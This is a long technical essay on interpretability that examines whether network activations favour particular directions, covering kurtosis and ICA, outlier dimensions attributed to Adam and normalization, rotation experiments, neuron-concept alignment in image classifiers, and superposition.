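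Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 1/64 anyway. Yao and colleagues also relay the objection that whitening can itself produce near-perpendicular directions, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

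They also added the male-to-female direction, converted with the causal inner product, to the model's final vector. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". However, the change in each log-odds equals the causal inner product between the concept's direction and the difference between the two word vectors, so this mostly restates the first result.

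High variance is also a poor guide to importance. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a small network learned to report the value of one bit in a string and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. It learned both perfectly, and its last layer computed both outputs from the same activations. The single bit, which was the easier feature, explained more than 50 percent of the variance in those activations, while the parity of the other four explained about 5 percent. The first few principal components clustered the inputs clearly by the single bit and showed little sign of the parity. The gap was smaller when the network was trained on the parity first, so part of the difference in variance came from the order of learning.

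### Beyond variance

Data with the same variance in every direction can still single out some directions. Consider two independent sources, each of which is 0 with probability 0.9 and $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with probability 0.05 each. Both have mean 0 and variance $0.1\times 10=1$. If we plot one against the other, 81 percent of the points lie at the origin, 18 percent at four points on the source axes, and the remaining 1 percent at the four corners of a square. The plot looks like a plus sign, with the source axes visible by eye.

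PCA cannot find them. The covariance matrix is the identity, and it remains the identity after any rotation $R$, because $RIR^\top=I$. Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance (for variables with mean zero), does distinguish the directions. Along a source axis it is $0.1\times 100=10$. At 45 degrees, the coordinate is $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$, which is $\pm\sqrt5$ on 18 percent of inputs, $\pm\sqrt{20}$ on 0.5 percent, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is still 1, but its kurtosis is

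$$0.18\times 25+0.005\times 400=6.5.$$

The general rule is easier to state for excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if we combine independent sources of variance 1 using weights $w_j$ whose squares add up to 1, the excess kurtosis of the result is

$$\sum_j w_j^4\,\text{excess}(s_j).$$

The fourth powers of the weights add up to 1 if only one weight is nonzero and to less than 1 otherwise, so mixing moves kurtosis towards 3. In the example, the kurtosis at an angle $\theta$ from a source axis is $3+7(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$, which is highest on the source axes and lowest halfway between them.

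The effect is much stronger with many sources. An equal mixture of 1,000 sources like these has an excess kurtosis of 0.007, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. A random direction in a large layer can therefore look almost perfectly Gaussian even if the layer contains many sparse, independent sources.

If the two sources are Gaussian with equal variance, the density at each point depends only on its distance from the origin. The cloud is round, so no statistic can distinguish one direction from another. Psychologists know this freedom of rotation from factor analysis. But a kurtosis of 3 in every direction doesn't prove that a cloud is round. If each source is active on one third of inputs instead of one tenth, with values $\pm\sqrt3$, its kurtosis is exactly 3, and so is that of every mixture. The points form a three-by-three grid, which isn't round, so a different statistic would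 identify the axes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover independent sources from an invertible linear mixture, up to their order and scale (including sign), provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. When there are more sources than dimensions, as in superposition, whether recovery is possible also depends on the directions in which the sources are mixed. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) analyzes this dependence.

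ICA has an advantage over PCA here because independence doesn't depend on an inner product. Suppose we read a source off an activation vector $h$ as $w^\top h$. Doubling $w$ leaves the kurtosis of the reading unchanged, so we don't have to decide which vectors have equal length. If an invertible map changes $h$ to $Ah$, the vector $A^{-\top}w$ gives the same readings.

### Two ways to measure kurtosis

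Imagine a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. We can compute kurtosis down a column, to see how one unit varies across inputs, or along a row, to see how the values of all the units are distributed on one input. The formula is the same for any list of numbers $r_1,\ldots,r_N$ with mean $\bar r$:

$$\frac{\frac1N\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac1N\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2\right)^2}.$$

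Neuroscientists call these *lifetime kurtosis* and *population kurtosis*, and *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* uses both to assess how sparse a code is. The examples so far used lifetime kurtosis, which can also be computed for directions that aren't native axes. Population kurtosis is computed for one vector across a complete set of axes.

Kurtosis for one unit across inputs can be quite different from kurtosis across units for one input. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) discusses recordings of 674 neurons in monkey visual cortex responding to 806 images. The average excess kurtosis was 3.50 for single neurons across images and 12.51 across neurons for single images. Dividing each neuron's responses by its own mean left the single-neuron average unchanged but raised the single-image average to 17.35, because kurtosis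 across units depends on how active the units are relative to one another.

High kurtosis across coordinates can therefore arise even when no single coordinate has heavy tails. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent Gaussian units, one of which has a standard deviation 30 times that of the others. Every unit has a kurtosis of 3 across inputs. But on an input where the large unit is one standard deviation from its mean, kurtosis across the coordinates is about 225.

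Kurtosis can also be high when no direction is statistically privileged. If we start with a perfectly round Gaussian cloud and make a random 1 percent of the vectors ten times longer, kurtosis across inputs rises to about 77 in every direction, but the cloud stays round. A large value along one direction is therefore evidence of statistical privilege only if other directions have smaller values.

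Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis across coordinates in their 2023 study of the residual stream, and argued that it should be about 3 if no basis is privileged. In that case, they reasoned, each feature should be represented by a random direction. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and then rescaling the whole vector to length one. In a large space, the coordinates of each feature direction $W_i$ therefore look like independent Gaussian draws. On a given input, coordinate $j$ of the activation vector is

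$$h_j=\sum_i x_i W_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so the coordinates of $h$ should look like Gaussian draws as well, with a kurtosis of about 3. Averaging over many tokens makes the estimate more precise.

The argument relies on the feature directions being random, so how the features' strengths vary across inputs doesn't matter. For a single random direction in $n$ dimensions, the expected kurtosis is $3(n-1)/(n+1)$. This is 2.995, slightly below 3, for the 1,280 coordinates of the paper's model, but only 1 for two coordinates, so the test makes sense only for large layers.

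A kurtosis clearly different from 3 on the native axes is informative, but a value of 3 may not be. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis could also produce a value of 3 if the features' strengths were themselves Gaussian, though they consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. Sparse features can produce it too, if each has its own unit and is active on one third of inputs, as in the grid example. The test also covers only the axes it is applied to. If 1,000 sparse, independent sources lay along perpendicular axes at a random rotation from the native ones, kurtosis across the native coordinates would be close to 3, but ICA could still find the sources.

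### Other data, other criteria

The favoured directions can change with the inputs even if the network stays the same. In the two-source example, variance is equal in every direction because the sources are uncorrelated. On inputs where their correlation is 0.02, PCA returns axes at 45 degrees, with variances of 1.02 and 0.98. Text contains many correlations of this kind. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, so they state their assumption for words drawn from the vocabulary, not from natural text. But a vocabulary is also a dataset, and sampling from it uniformly gives an obscure word fragment as much weight as "the".

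The directions singled out depend on the criterion as well as the data. Suppose the same two sources push the layer's state along directions at 0 and 60 degrees. The widest direction of the cloud is halfway between them, at 30 degrees, and the other principal axis is at 120 degrees. PCA returns these two axes and so misses both source directions, which ICA finds.

Even then, "the direction of a source" has two meanings. The first source moves the state along 0 degrees, but to read its value without interference from the second, we have to project onto −30 degrees, which is perpendicular to the direction in which the second source moves the state. Kurtosis is 10 for that projection and about 7.8 for a projection onto 0 degrees. For this reason, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of ICA on language models, keeps separate matrices for reading and writing components.

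A sparsity criterion can select directions that differ from both. If two sources are often active together, a sparse autoencoder may do better with a third dictionary entry for the combination, because one active entry can then replace two. An independence criterion provides no reason to add this entry. The learned dictionary can also vary between training runs.

Liu and Han compared directions from ICA and from public SAEs on a million token positions in each of three small language models, after scaling every activation vector to length one. Activations along random directions were close to Gaussian, those along SAE directions had higher kurtosis, and those along ICA directions had the highest. The ICA result is unsurprising because ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions, but SAEs are not trained to find them. The two methods found overlapping sets of directions, and some ICA components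 had no close match in the SAE.

Searching for high kurtosis favours rare features. A source that is zero except on a fraction $q$ of inputs, where it takes one of two opposite values equally often, has a kurtosis of $1/q$. If it is active on one input in a thousand, its kurtosis is 1,000. A source that is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, so a search for high values would miss it. This fits Liu and Han's observation that components with higher kurtosis tended to depend on less context. For example, a component that responded to the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298, compared with 31 for one that responded to gaming language.

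Neither PCA on raw activations nor ICA takes into account which directions correspond to units. If we rotate the two-source cloud by 30 degrees, its kurtosis peaks at 30 and 120 degrees and is lower along the native axes. The favoured directions will lie along the native axes only if something in the architecture or the training process ties them to the units.

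## Why do some residual-stream coordinates stand out?

In the residual streams of many language models, some of the favoured directions lie along native axes. According to a 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than those in the other coordinates. Researchers call these coordinates *outlier dimensions*. Much of the research on them comes from people trying to run models at low precision, which outliers make difficult.

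Coordinates that stand out are hard to explain because the architecture treats all residual coordinates nearly alike. If a model's feature directions are unrelated to the coordinate axes, each feature in a $d$-dimensional stream should contribute about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length to each coordinate, or about 3 percent when $d = 1{,}280$. Even a very strong feature would then be spread over many coordinates, so none would stand out.

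### Ruling out causes

Elhage and colleagues removed the possible causes one at a time. They counted a value in the stream as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The kurtosis before rotation shows that the native axes are far from typical. The drop to about 3 after a random rotation is expected, because such a rotation does this to nearly any vector in a high-dimensional space.

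LayerNorm depends on the stream's axes, but that dependence isn't what causes the heavy tails. A model trained with a variant of LayerNorm that lacks it still had heavy tails, and performed as well as the original. Normalization in general could still be a cause, because the variant also normalizes.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits, so a network might do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating the finished model should hurt its performance. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the variant, its loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The finished model therefore doesn't rely on its native axes for precision.

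Precision might still matter during training, so they also trained two models with rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same fixed random rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back. The stream was therefore stored in different axes from those the layers' weights acted on. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 on the storage axes, but on the weights' axes the same activations had tails about as heavy as in the original model.

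In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes. Kurtosis on the stored axes was again about 3. This time the tails were also small on the axes of the weights and appeared mainly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer has only a small effect, and that large outliers emerge when all layers work in the same basis.

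Both rotated models learned as well as the original, which is further evidence against the precision hypothesis. More importantly, the outliers followed the axes of the weights, so whatever aligns them probably acts on the weights. The optimizer acts on the weights by turning gradients into updates, and the one used here, Adam, rescales each weight's update separately. But Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by elimination, without training a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that some unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

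### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square. Ignoring $\epsilon$, every weight therefore moves by the same amount, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

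Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we turn the axes 45 degrees anticlockwise, the gradient's coordinates become about (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step on those axes is (1, −1). In the original axes, this step is about (1.41, 0). The two steps are 45 degrees apart, even though the gradient and the rule are the same. Plain gradient descent steps along (3, 1) whichever axes we use.

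Adam's step depends on the basis because Adam squares each gradient entry separately. If it instead divided both entries by their shared root mean square, $\sqrt5$, its step would be about (1.34, 0.45), in the direction of the gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that an update rule that applies one fixed function to each entry of the current gradient can respect all rotations only if that function is linear. Adam does respect reordering and sign flips, the same transformations that a tanh layer allows.

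Singh classifies the common optimizers by whether they depend on the axes. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do, as Adam does. Gradient descent doesn't, with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients), and neither do two newer optimizers, Shampoo and Muon. We can check this for Muon, which works on a whole weight matrix at once. If we ignore momentum, Muon replaces the gradient matrix $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ with $UV^\top$, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If a rotation $Q$ changes the gradient to $GQ = U\Sigma (V^\top Q)$, Muon's step changes to $UV^\top Q$, which is the old step rotated by $Q$.

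These rules act on weights, but the outliers are in activations. The two are connected because a matrix that writes to the stream has one row of weights for each stream coordinate. An optimizer that treats each weight separately therefore treats the stream's native axes differently from rotated axes.

Singh tested for this kind of dependence by training "twins" on addition modulo 47. Twins are two copies of a small transformer that compute the same function at the start but have differently rotated weights inside their attention heads. After one step of Adam, the twins' outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of two copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the twins' products of query and key weights were 56 percent apart, a difference that no rotation within the heads could remove. Under gradient descent, twins stayed as close as rounding error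 allowed.

The data's axes also matter. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) showed in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that even a small rotation of the data changes the linear classifier that adaptive optimizers find.

### Training with other optimizers

The most direct test is to change only the optimizer. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories reached an excess kurtosis above 100 with Adam, but stayed near 0 throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison is practical only for small models.

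Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They also built OrthoAdam, an optimizer that does during training what the (3, 1) example did by hand. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Each weight matrix gets its own rotation, so the layers share no set of axes on which large values could build up.

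| Optimizer | Mean kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam row is the most informative because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's per-entry scaling and most of its speed. If adaptive step sizes caused outliers regardless of the axes, OrthoAdam should have produced them too.

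The models in this table also had two changes to their architecture, and OrthoAdam needed both. One was an RMSNorm with a single learned multiplier. Under OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 188 when Kaul and colleagues went back to LayerNorm, and 381 when they gave RMSNorm a separate multiplier for each coordinate. This makes sense because both alternatives depend on the stream's axes. It is also compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that outliers can survive the removal of either LayerNorm or Adam if the other remains.

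The other change, to softmax, is harder to reconcile with the symmetry argument. In ordinary attention, a head's weights over positions must add up to 1, so some position gets weight even when none is useful. This is usually the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Kaul and colleagues used a variant of softmax that allows a head to attend to nothing. With ordinary softmax, kurtosis under OrthoAdam was 323. The symmetry argument doesn't explain why ordinary softmax should bring coordinate-aligned outliers back, since softmax acts on attention scores and not on the stream's individual coordinates.

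The paper's longer training runs suggest that these outliers were strongest on the first token. In GPT-2 with ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. In a Llama-2 model of the same size, the switch made almost no difference on either. Adam is clearly part of the explanation, but on this evidence I wouldn't call it the whole explanation.

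In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Muon at a larger scale, training versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 361 with Muon, and 1,575 with the usual compromise of using Muon for most weights and Adam for the token embeddings.

They kept this compromise and removed the remaining dependence on the axes. They gave RMSNorm a single multiplier and put a learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream, so that Adam no longer worked on the stream's own axes. Excess kurtosis was 67 or 703 with only one of these changes, depending on which, and 0.04 with both. It also stayed near zero when they trained the model on a trillion tokens. At full precision, the version without outliers had an average benchmark score of 41.4, against 41.5 for the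 Adam version, so the outliers weren't necessary for good performance.

Developers now train several large models with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds that Kimi K2's developers used a variant of it. The second paper also notes that developers typically pair Muon with Adam for the embeddings, the combination that barely helped in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. A model trained with Muon may therefore still have outlier dimensions.

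Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning seems to matter much less. In the experiments in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two.

### Size and alignment

An explanation of an outlier dimension has to cover both why activations are so large along some direction and why that direction is a native axis. Symmetry is relevant only to the second question. A component that treats all axes alike can't single out a particular coordinate, but it can help make activations large along some direction.

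He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, give an equation that helps separate the two. Put the activations for $n$ inputs in a table $X$ with one row per input and $d$ columns, and scale them so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

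Kurtosis here compares the typical sizes of the columns. It is 1 if all columns are equally large and $d$ if only one column is nonzero. The right side contains only dot products between activation vectors, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation can therefore only change how the left side's total is divided between kurtosis and the correlations among columns.

As an extreme case, suppose every input produces the same vector, of length $\sqrt d$. The right side is then at its maximum for vectors of that length. Kurtosis is $d$ if the vector lies along one axis and 1 if it points equally along all of them. So when different inputs produce similar activation vectors, a large outlier is possible, but whether one appears depends on how those vectors line up with the axes. In the Adam-trained models that He and colleagues studied, kurtosis tended to be highest in the layers where activations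 for different inputs were most alike.

Removing normalization, along with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers even under AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis went above 600 with normalization and stayed below 10 without it. But the outliers remained when normalization was kept and only its learned multipliers were removed, which left it with no preferred axes. Normalization must therefore contribute to the size of outliers in some way that doesn't depend on its having preferred axes.

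He et al. also compared AdamW with SOAP, which runs AdamW on rotated axes computed from the gradients during training. In a 125-million-parameter model with normalization, using SOAP instead of AdamW reduced kurtosis from 61 to 5 and slightly improved perplexity.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, looked at how the largest values grow during training. They focused on the attention-sink token, where the most extreme values occur. A coordinate of the stream grows if training pushes up the weights that write to it faster than weight decay shrinks them. They measured the push as a fractional growth rate,

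$$G=\frac{-\langle w,g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $w$ is the set of weights that write to the coordinate and $g$ is their gradient. With raw gradients, $G$ was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, while the decay rate was 0.01. On this measure they should have been shrinking. After Adam's rescaling, the push was above the decay rate for the large coordinates and near zero for random ones.

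If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 1, gradient descent moves the second 1,000 times faster, but Adam moves both at about the same speed. A small but consistent gradient can therefore have a large effect under Adam, which helps explain how Adam can keep a coordinate large.

It does not explain which coordinates come to stand out. The rescaled push was about the same for large coordinates that stayed large as for those that later collapsed, and McClendon and colleagues leave the selection mechanism open. Three Pythia-410m runs with different random seeds had no coordinates in common among their top three. In the run they followed most closely, however, the top coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. This early settling would fit with the small effect of changing the optimizer during fine-tuning.

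The size of the outliers doesn't seem closely related to how good a model is. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), two models that differed only in learning rate had perplexities of 10.1 and 10.2, but their largest activations were 3,818 and 2,723.

### What survives a rotation

In one of the Pythia runs, coordinate 357 is among the largest at the attention sink. We can rewrite that model's LayerNorms as RMSNorms without changing its function, and then rotate the whole model. This spreads the large value over all the columns, so column 357 no longer stands out. But activations along the direction that used to be coordinate 357 are just as large, and they have the same effect as before on every layer that reads the stream, because the weights were rotated too.

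McClendon and colleagues found that at step 16,000, deleting the top three coordinates together lowered attention to the sink by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. In the rotated model, deleting the three corresponding rotated directions would lower attention by the same amount, apart from rounding error, but deleting any three coordinates would not have a comparable effect.

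So a direction that matters to the model still matters after the rotation, even though it is no longer one of the stored axes. The model's computation doesn't depend on the direction matching a column number. Elhage and colleagues asked separately what the outliers represent and why they are aligned with the basis. Answering one question needn't tell us anything about the other. We might find out that a direction helps create an attention sink without knowing why it became coordinate 357. And even if Adam caused the alignment, the direction could still be useful to the model.

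The match doesn't affect the function that the model computes at full precision, but it makes a big difference to rounding, which acts on each coordinate separately. The trillion-token model of Park, Lee and colleagues averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks after rounding to four bits. Its Adam-trained counterpart, rounded the same way, averaged 26.5 and was close to guessing on many of them. The match would also matter if someone kept training the rotated model with Adam, because the updates would differ from those of the original.

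### Is training a fourth source of privilege?

Even Adam's first step depends on the axes of the weights, and none of the three senses of privilege quite covers this dependence. The architecture of a model with single-multiplier RMSNorm has no preferred axes in the residual stream. At the start of training, when the weights are random, the activations needn't favour any axes either. The dependence also doesn't come from how an analyst displays the data.

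We could define a fourth sense by analogy with architectural privilege, in which a set of directions is privileged by training if the training procedure treats it differently from its rotations. To test for this, we would rotate the initial weights in a way that preserves the model's function, train as usual, and compare the result with an unrotated run. Singh's twins are an example of this test. As with architectural privilege, we can often predict the outcome from equations, in this case the optimizer's.

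The argument against a fourth sense is that Adam acts only during training, whereas a ReLU acts on its neurons every time the network runs. Two models with identical weights behave identically, even if one was trained with Adam and the other with SGD. If Adam left no trace in a model's weights or activations, saying that training privileged the coordinate axes would describe the model's training history rather than the finished model.

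I think this argument is right, and that training belongs on a list of causes. Training can produce statistical privilege where the architecture gives no reason to expect any, and the outlier dimensions are the best example. It can also have effects unrelated to stored axes. For instance, Singh's Adam-trained twins differed in the attention computation itself, and that difference would remain however we described the weights.

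The 2021 argument that studying individual coordinates of the residual stream makes little sense was based only on the architecture. If a model was trained with Adam, its coordinates are worth checking, even though some of what stands out may be a by-product of how Adam scales its steps.

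## Do interpretable features line up with neurons?

A layer's activation function acts only along the neuron axes. If this shapes what a network learns, single neurons should match human-recognisable properties more often than random directions do. Two early tests of this, both on image classifiers, reached opposite conclusions.

### Two early tests

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran new images through a trained network and collected the ones that activated a given unit most. These are the images with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $e_i$ is the native axis of unit $i$. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and collected the images with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot v$. They did this for a handwritten-digit classifier and for AlexNet, an early deep network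 that classifies photographs.

The images for each random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for each unit. In the digit network, for example, one unit responded to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

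They judged the images by eye and gave no counts. Almost any direction could also pass this test. Similar images tend to have similar activation vectors, so the images that reach furthest in a given direction will often come from one cluster and look alike. The experiment is good evidence that random directions can have recognisable themes, but weak evidence that they match concepts as well as units do.

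Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects, parts and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image locations. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions labelled with each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either covers. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and for each layer they counted the different concepts that its units detected.

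They applied this to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Randomly rotating the layer's activations reduced the number of detected concepts by 80 percent, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The rotation destroyed no information, because a network that first undoes it computes exactly what the original did. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, found a large drop in two more AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects.

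These results can be reconciled. A fifth of the concepts remained after the rotation, so some random directions match a concept, as one would expect from the 2013 paper. But a random direction in this layer mixes all 256 units, each with a weight of about 1/16. If different units detect different things, the mixture's highest values come from many of them, and no single concept covers the marked regions well. I think the 2017 experiment is the better test because it compares the two sets of axes on the same scale. It establishes that concepts lined up with AlexNet's units, but only for concepts in the dataset, and it doesn't explain why.

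### Removing the ReLU

The activation function is the most obvious explanation for why concepts align with neurons, since a ReLU layer's symmetries single out its neuron axes, while a linear layer's symmetries don't single out any axes. If this explanation is right, then in a layer without a ReLU, the neuron axes should match concepts no better than other directions do.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier built from blocks that each add their output to a running sum. An ordinary ResNet applies a ReLU to the sum after every block. They trained a version without this ReLU, which classified 76.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, and also examined ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no activation function there either. They repeated the rotation test on all three networks.

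In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as the axes rotated away from the native ones. In the version without the ReLU it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose. The symmetry argument predicts both ResNet results but not the rise in ConvNeXt. If an architecture has no preferred axes, its native axes should be about as interpretable as random ones, not less.

The comparison is complicated because the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet in any given basis. If the ReLU only lined up existing features with the units, removing it should have left a layer resembling the ordinary ResNet's after a random rotation. The lower counts suggest that removing it also changed which features the layer represents, or how easily this method can detect them. A network that starts with few interpretable units also has fewer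 to lose under rotation. And the ordinary ResNet used weights that someone else had trained, so the activation function may not have been the only difference between it and the networks without the ReLU.

Inside the blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to increase with rotation in both the ordinary and the modified ResNet. This is harder to explain because the blocks contain their own ReLUs, so under the simple account the share should decrease, at least in layers that feed directly into a ReLU. An activation function seems to make alignment with neurons possible but not guaranteed.

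### Moving the activation function's axes

Another way to test the activation function's role is to keep it but apply it along different axes. George Bird did this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, using small networks that compress and reconstruct images of digits or everyday objects. Bird applied tanh along directions that didn't match the native axes to see whether the activations would align with those directions or with the stored coordinates.

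The method takes its name from a cone of directions that sweeps around like a spotlight. Bird picked two of the directions along which the function acts, and turned a vector $b(\theta)$ of length one through a full circle in the plane that contains them. At each angle, the measurement is the share of activation vectors that point nearly the same way:

$$f(\theta)=\frac{\text{number of activation vectors } h \text{ with } \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot b(\theta)\ge\epsilon}{\text{number of activation vectors}}.$$

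With $\epsilon=0.9$, the cone extends about 26 degrees from its axis. In a layer with 24 units, this cone covers a tiny part of the space, so the share of vectors inside it stays near zero if they are spread evenly. If the vectors cluster around the function's directions, the share peaks whenever the spotlight crosses one of those directions.

Such peaks were absent before training. After training, the share was higher near the function's directions than away from them. It reached about 90 percent of the dataset in some planes but stayed close to zero in others, so the activations had clustered around only some of the available directions. Bird found no comparable pattern in planes formed by the native axes or by random ones. With some less common arrangements of directions, the activations clustered opposite the function's directions instead of along them.

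This is the clearest evidence that the activation function, rather than the order in which a computer stores the numbers, determines where activations gather. The optimizer doesn't explain the pattern either, because Bird trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum, which, unlike Adam, treats all axes alike. The layer under study also had no activation function before it, so tanh couldn't have moved the vectors into place directly, and training must have produced weights that put them there.

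Clustering alone is no evidence that the directions have meaning, and the evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence for clustering. Bird checked how some of the function's directions responded to different categories of image. One direction gave negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer, which Bird read as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. But it was also positive for trucks. Bird picked the examples by hand, called the interpretations subjective, and found other directions that didn't vary by category.

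### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Even where the native axes have an advantage, many neurons don have a single clear meaning. In one image classifier, the same neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* and neurons with one meaning *monosemantic*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They proposed that superposition works against the activation function's tendency to align features with neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

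The benefits of superposition outweigh its drawbacks when features are rare, and a small example from the paper shows why. Suppose a network has to store two equally important features in one number and then recover both. Each feature is present with probability $p$, and its value when present is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

The network could store only the first feature, $x_1$, and always guess the average for the second, $x_2$. The expected squared error is then $p/3-p^2/4$. It could instead store $h=x_1-x_2$ and read the features back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is present, this recovers both values exactly. If both are present, each readout is off by the smaller of the two feature values, so the expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

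Sharing the number is therefore better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. The advantage grows quickly as features become rarer, because the error from ignoring a feature is roughly proportional to $p$, while the error from sharing is proportional to $p^2$. If each feature is present on one input in a hundred, sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 100.

This example has no neurons in the strict sense, because no function acts on $h$ itself. To see how superposition interacts with neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

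$$h=\text{ReLU}(Wx),\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

They gave the model ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and varied how often the features were present.

| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | Five features, each with its own neuron |
| 20 to 50 percent | Three features with their own neurons, and three that share two neurons |
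| 15 percent | Two features with their own neurons, and five that share three neurons |
| 12 percent | One feature with its own neuron, and six that share four neurons |
| 5 to 8 percent | Eight features that share all five neurons |
| 4 percent or less | Ten features, each represented by a pair of neurons |

Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can thus exist in the same layer, with the most important features getting neurons of their own. The same architecture gives complete alignment at the top of the table and none at the bottom, so we can't predict the degree of alignment from the activation function alone. We also need to know how many useful features there are and how rare they are.

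The last row also shows that the native axes can matter even when neurons are polysemantic. Each of the ten features uses a different pair of the five neurons, so every neuron is involved in four features. Each feature involves only two neurons, whereas a random direction would involve all five. A search for one meaning per neuron would find none, even though the features are arranged systematically around the neuron axes.

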